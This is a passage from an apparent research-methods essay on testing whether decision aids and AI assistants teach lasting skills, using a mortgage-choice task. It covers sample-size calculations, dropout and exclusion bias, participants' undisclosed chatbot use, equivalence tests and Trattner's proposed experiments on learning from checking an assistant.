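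- the borrower will repay the loan after a year
- the loan is twice as large
- a fourth bank makes an offer
- the borrower is ten years older

Which rates matter depends only on how long the borrower keeps the loan. The question should come last, since it gives people a strong hint about the misleading task.

Becker and colleagues suggest asking people to rate how obligated they felt and how much they agreed with the advice. Researchers should collect both ratings at the end of the first session, while people still remember their reasons. The table shows the pattern that each explanation predicts.

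| Explanation | Suitable mortgages, weeks later | One-year borrowers | Question about why | Main reason for following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Long-term rates first | First-year rates first | Correct | It made sense |
| Habit | Long-term rates first | Long-term rates first | Wrong or vague | Either |
| Compliance, nothing learned | Same search as in the pretest | Same search as in the pretest | Wrong or vague | It seemed expected |

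Real people will be harder to classify. Some will comply at first and understand the strategy later. Others will remember the advice and keep following it because they assume the researchers still want them to. Giving the second session a different title and look would reduce that pressure, much as Sellier and colleagues hid the link between their training and the business case. People may also not decide that the advice made sense until it has earned them money.

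Comparing people who gave different answers can't prove what caused the learning, because keener people may both understand more and choose better. Researchers could get stronger evidence by adding a one-sentence explanation to the instructions for a random half of the aid group, for example that the last rate applies for 25 of the 31 years. If that half does better with one-year borrowers than the other half, understanding has probably helped them adapt.

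### Does remembering one sentence count?

The mortgage advice is two sentences long, and its main point fits in one. A woman who remembers only "look up the long-term rates first" could pass the test four weeks later. One might object that she has only memorised the aid, and that a written note would work as well.

But unlike a note, her memory is not an aid. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's persistence test for a boost does not require the lesson to be complicated, and the sunk-cost rule also fits in a sentence. Trattner's distinction between storing an answer and learning a rule is more useful. Someone who remembers that a sports drink works has stored an answer, while someone who remembers to ask whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim has learned a rule she can use on any topic. By that standard, remembering where to look is at least part of competence, but remembering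 which of ten practice loans was the cheapest is not.

The missing part is recognising when the rule applies. Trattner distinguishes this from being able to use the rule when told that it applies. Researchers can test both by asking people, after their last choice, to write down any advice they remember. Some will state the rule but not have used it, which suggests that they didn't recognise when it applied or didn't make the effort. Others will have used it without being able to state it.

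It therefore makes sense to report results for both new long-term mortgages and one-year borrowers. People who do better on the new long-term mortgages have kept a useful strategy. If they also do at least as well as the practice group with one-year borrowers, they have gained competence in a fuller sense. If they do worse there, the value of what they learned depends on how many of their real decisions suit the strategy. If people who read the sentence once do as well as people who had it on the screen ten times, practice with the aid added no benefit beyond that single reading.

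### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually plan for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Callaway and colleagues' tutor gives a range of plausible values for d. Its lead over practice alone was 0.69 on the flight task a day after training, 0.44 on the same task straight after training and 0.18 on the road trip.

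| Effect size (d) | People per group at the final test | Recruits per group if 16.5% drop out | Recruits for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 33 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.44 | 81 | 97 | 388 |
| 0.18 | 484 | 580 | 2,320 |

Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many people. Becker and colleagues had about 55 people in each of two groups, which was enough to detect the large effect of having the aid. A study of that size would usually be too small to detect a learning gain from an aid if the gain were the size of the tutor's far transfer.

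The 16.5% is the share of people who didn't return after one day in Callaway and colleagues' retention experiment. More people will probably drop out over a longer delay, though not always. Trattner describes a study in which 474 of 552 people returned after a median of eight days, a loss of 14%. If 27% dropped out, as in Rani and colleagues' month-long study, researchers would have to recruit about 660 people per group to end up with 484.

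A pretest can reduce the number of people a study needs. If pretest and later scores correlate at 0.5, a study using a statistical model that adjusts for the pretest score needs 363 people instead of 484, about a quarter fewer. Subtracting the pretest score, as in the formula for the learning gain, doesn't reduce the number at that correlation, so researchers should use the adjusted model for the statistical test and the subtraction to explain the result.

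Making several comparisons further increases the number of people needed. The four-group experiment allows at least three, between the aid group and each of the others. With a standard correction for three tests, each group needs about a third more people, bringing it to 646 for the smallest effect. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance. Here it should be between practice with the aid and practice without it, measured four weeks later.

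### What could distort the result

Unequal exclusions can produce an apparent learning gain even when nobody has learned anything. In the first fraction experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the researchers excluded people based on their practice scores, which the chatbot had raised in only one group. Dropout can have the same effect. Suppose that each group has 20 weak choosers who would score 30 and 80 others who would score 70, for an average of 62. If half of the weak choosers in the aid group drop out, that group's average rises to 65.6 without any learning. Researchers should base exclusions on the pretest alone and keep everyone else in their assigned group. They should also recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left, even if dropout rates are equal, because different kinds of people may have left each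 group.

Removing the aid also changes the screen, and people used to a red box of advice above the table may hesitate simply because it is gone. The neutral text shown to the practice group solves this problem if it disappears at the same time as the advice and gives no hint about where to look. For instance, it could explain how to click on a rate.

People may also try less hard once the aid has gone. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, people looked nothing up on 21% of the trials where they departed from the strategy. Someone who looks nothing up may have forgotten the strategy or may not care, so researchers should count such trials separately and record how long people take. They could also test effort directly by paying several times the usual bonus on a random half of the unaided problems. If the aid group catches up on those problems, low effort rather than lack of skill explains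 its shortfall on the others.

Outside AI use is harder to detect. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. The users had help from ChatGPT on 1% of 712,930 submissions, although 68% of them had used it for at least one. Just 5% of the users accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate may be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services. In a set of surveys with 250 people, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found rates of AI use from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, a rival platform.

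People can use a chatbot for a mortgage choice even if they answer by clicking instead of typing. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Hidden rates offer some protection, since a chatbot can't compare rates that the person hasn't opened. But the person can still ask it where to look first, which is what the experiment tests. If people in the aid group have become used to asking for help, they may do this more often than the others, and any resulting gain in their scores would look like learning.

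Telling people not to use AI is a weak safeguard. In 60 of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, the instructions had clearly prohibited it, and all of those workers were still paid. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but for a task with little typing, long pauses and switches to another window would be more informative. A supervised second session would be safer still. Researchers can't control what people do during the four weeks between sessions, so they should ask them at the end whether they have looked for a mortgage or discussed one with a chatbot.

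Aided scores can be misleading as a measure of learning, although using them would save money. Trattner simulated people working with an assistant that was always right. Their accuracy during practice was negatively correlated with their accuracy 90 days later (median correlation −0.31), because it came from copying the assistant. How often they checked the evidence was positively correlated with later accuracy (0.22 to 0.42). These results come from his model, not from observations, but they match what happened in the Othello experiment.

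Unaided accuracy can also mislead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that people can score higher after practising diagnoses with AI because they become more inclined to give one particular answer, without getting better at telling cases apart. Random rates and the one-year borrowers guard against this in the mortgage task.

### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant difference does not show that the aid taught people nothing. Suppose 81 people per group finish the experiment and the aid and practice groups have exactly the same average. The 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −0.31 to +0.31 standard deviations, which includes a gain as large as the tutor's far transfer and a loss of the same size. With 484 people per group, the interval would run from −0.13 to +0.13, and the researchers could rule out both.

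To conclude that two kinds of practice are equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference is smaller than that in either direction. This takes at least as many people as detecting a difference of that size. Trattner calculates that ruling out a 2-point difference in his test of how well people judge claims would take about 530 people per group.

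A result can also fail both tests, as in the study with 474 returning participants. Some had practised with an AI that gave its verdict first, and others with one that showed the evidence and asked for their judgement before giving its verdict. Eight days later, the odds of a correct unaided judgement were about 21% lower in the evidence-first group. The difference just missed significance (p = .052), and an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points was also inconclusive. Trattner treats such a result as unresolved, which is more accurate than calling it "no effect".

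To measure the assistant's immediate value, the researchers gave everyone in the AI groups four claims with it and then four without it. Accuracy fell by 19 points in one group and 28 in the other. The fixed order was another mistake, because some of the fall could reflect tiredness. Trattner now recommends deciding at random, for each claim, whether the assistant is available.

### Trattner's tests of why people learn

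The model experiment would show whether people learn from an aid, but only partly why. Trattner proposes a separate experiment to test his explanation that people learn from the checks they make. It has seven kinds of practice, each followed by a correct explanation. Six of these pair one of two tasks with one of three assistants. One task lets people copy the assistant's verdict, and the other requires them to check the evidence. One assistant is always right, one is always right but people are told it sometimes errs, and one does sometimes err.

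In the seventh condition, people do a task that takes as long as the one with the required check but doesn't require the check. If they learn more than people who can copy, effort alone must teach something, which would contradict his theory.

The main comparison covers the two assistants that are always right, each with both tasks. People who use them see identical verdicts and explanations, so any difference in learning must come from the task or from what people heard about the assistant. With 530 people in each of the four conditions, this comparison needs about 2,100 people at the final test, months after practice.

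Trattner adds conditions for counting a result against the theory. People who hear that the assistant errs must rate it less reliable before they see its first verdict. The final test must include a rule that nobody in that group practised, because an improvement there would suggest that people had become more careful in general. It must also include claims that deserve acceptance, so that people who have merely become suspicious don't appear to have learned.

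None of the seven groups practises without an assistant, so this experiment can't measure a learning gain as defined here. Trattner suggests adding a group that sees the same claims and explanations without any verdict, which would provide the missing comparison.

Researchers could run the same test on mortgages with an aid that recommends the cheapest loan. Half the participants would only have to choose a loan, which they could do by copying the aid's recommendation. The other half would also have to say which change in the borrower's plans would make a different loan the cheapest. They couldn't get that from the recommendation, so they would have to look up the rates.
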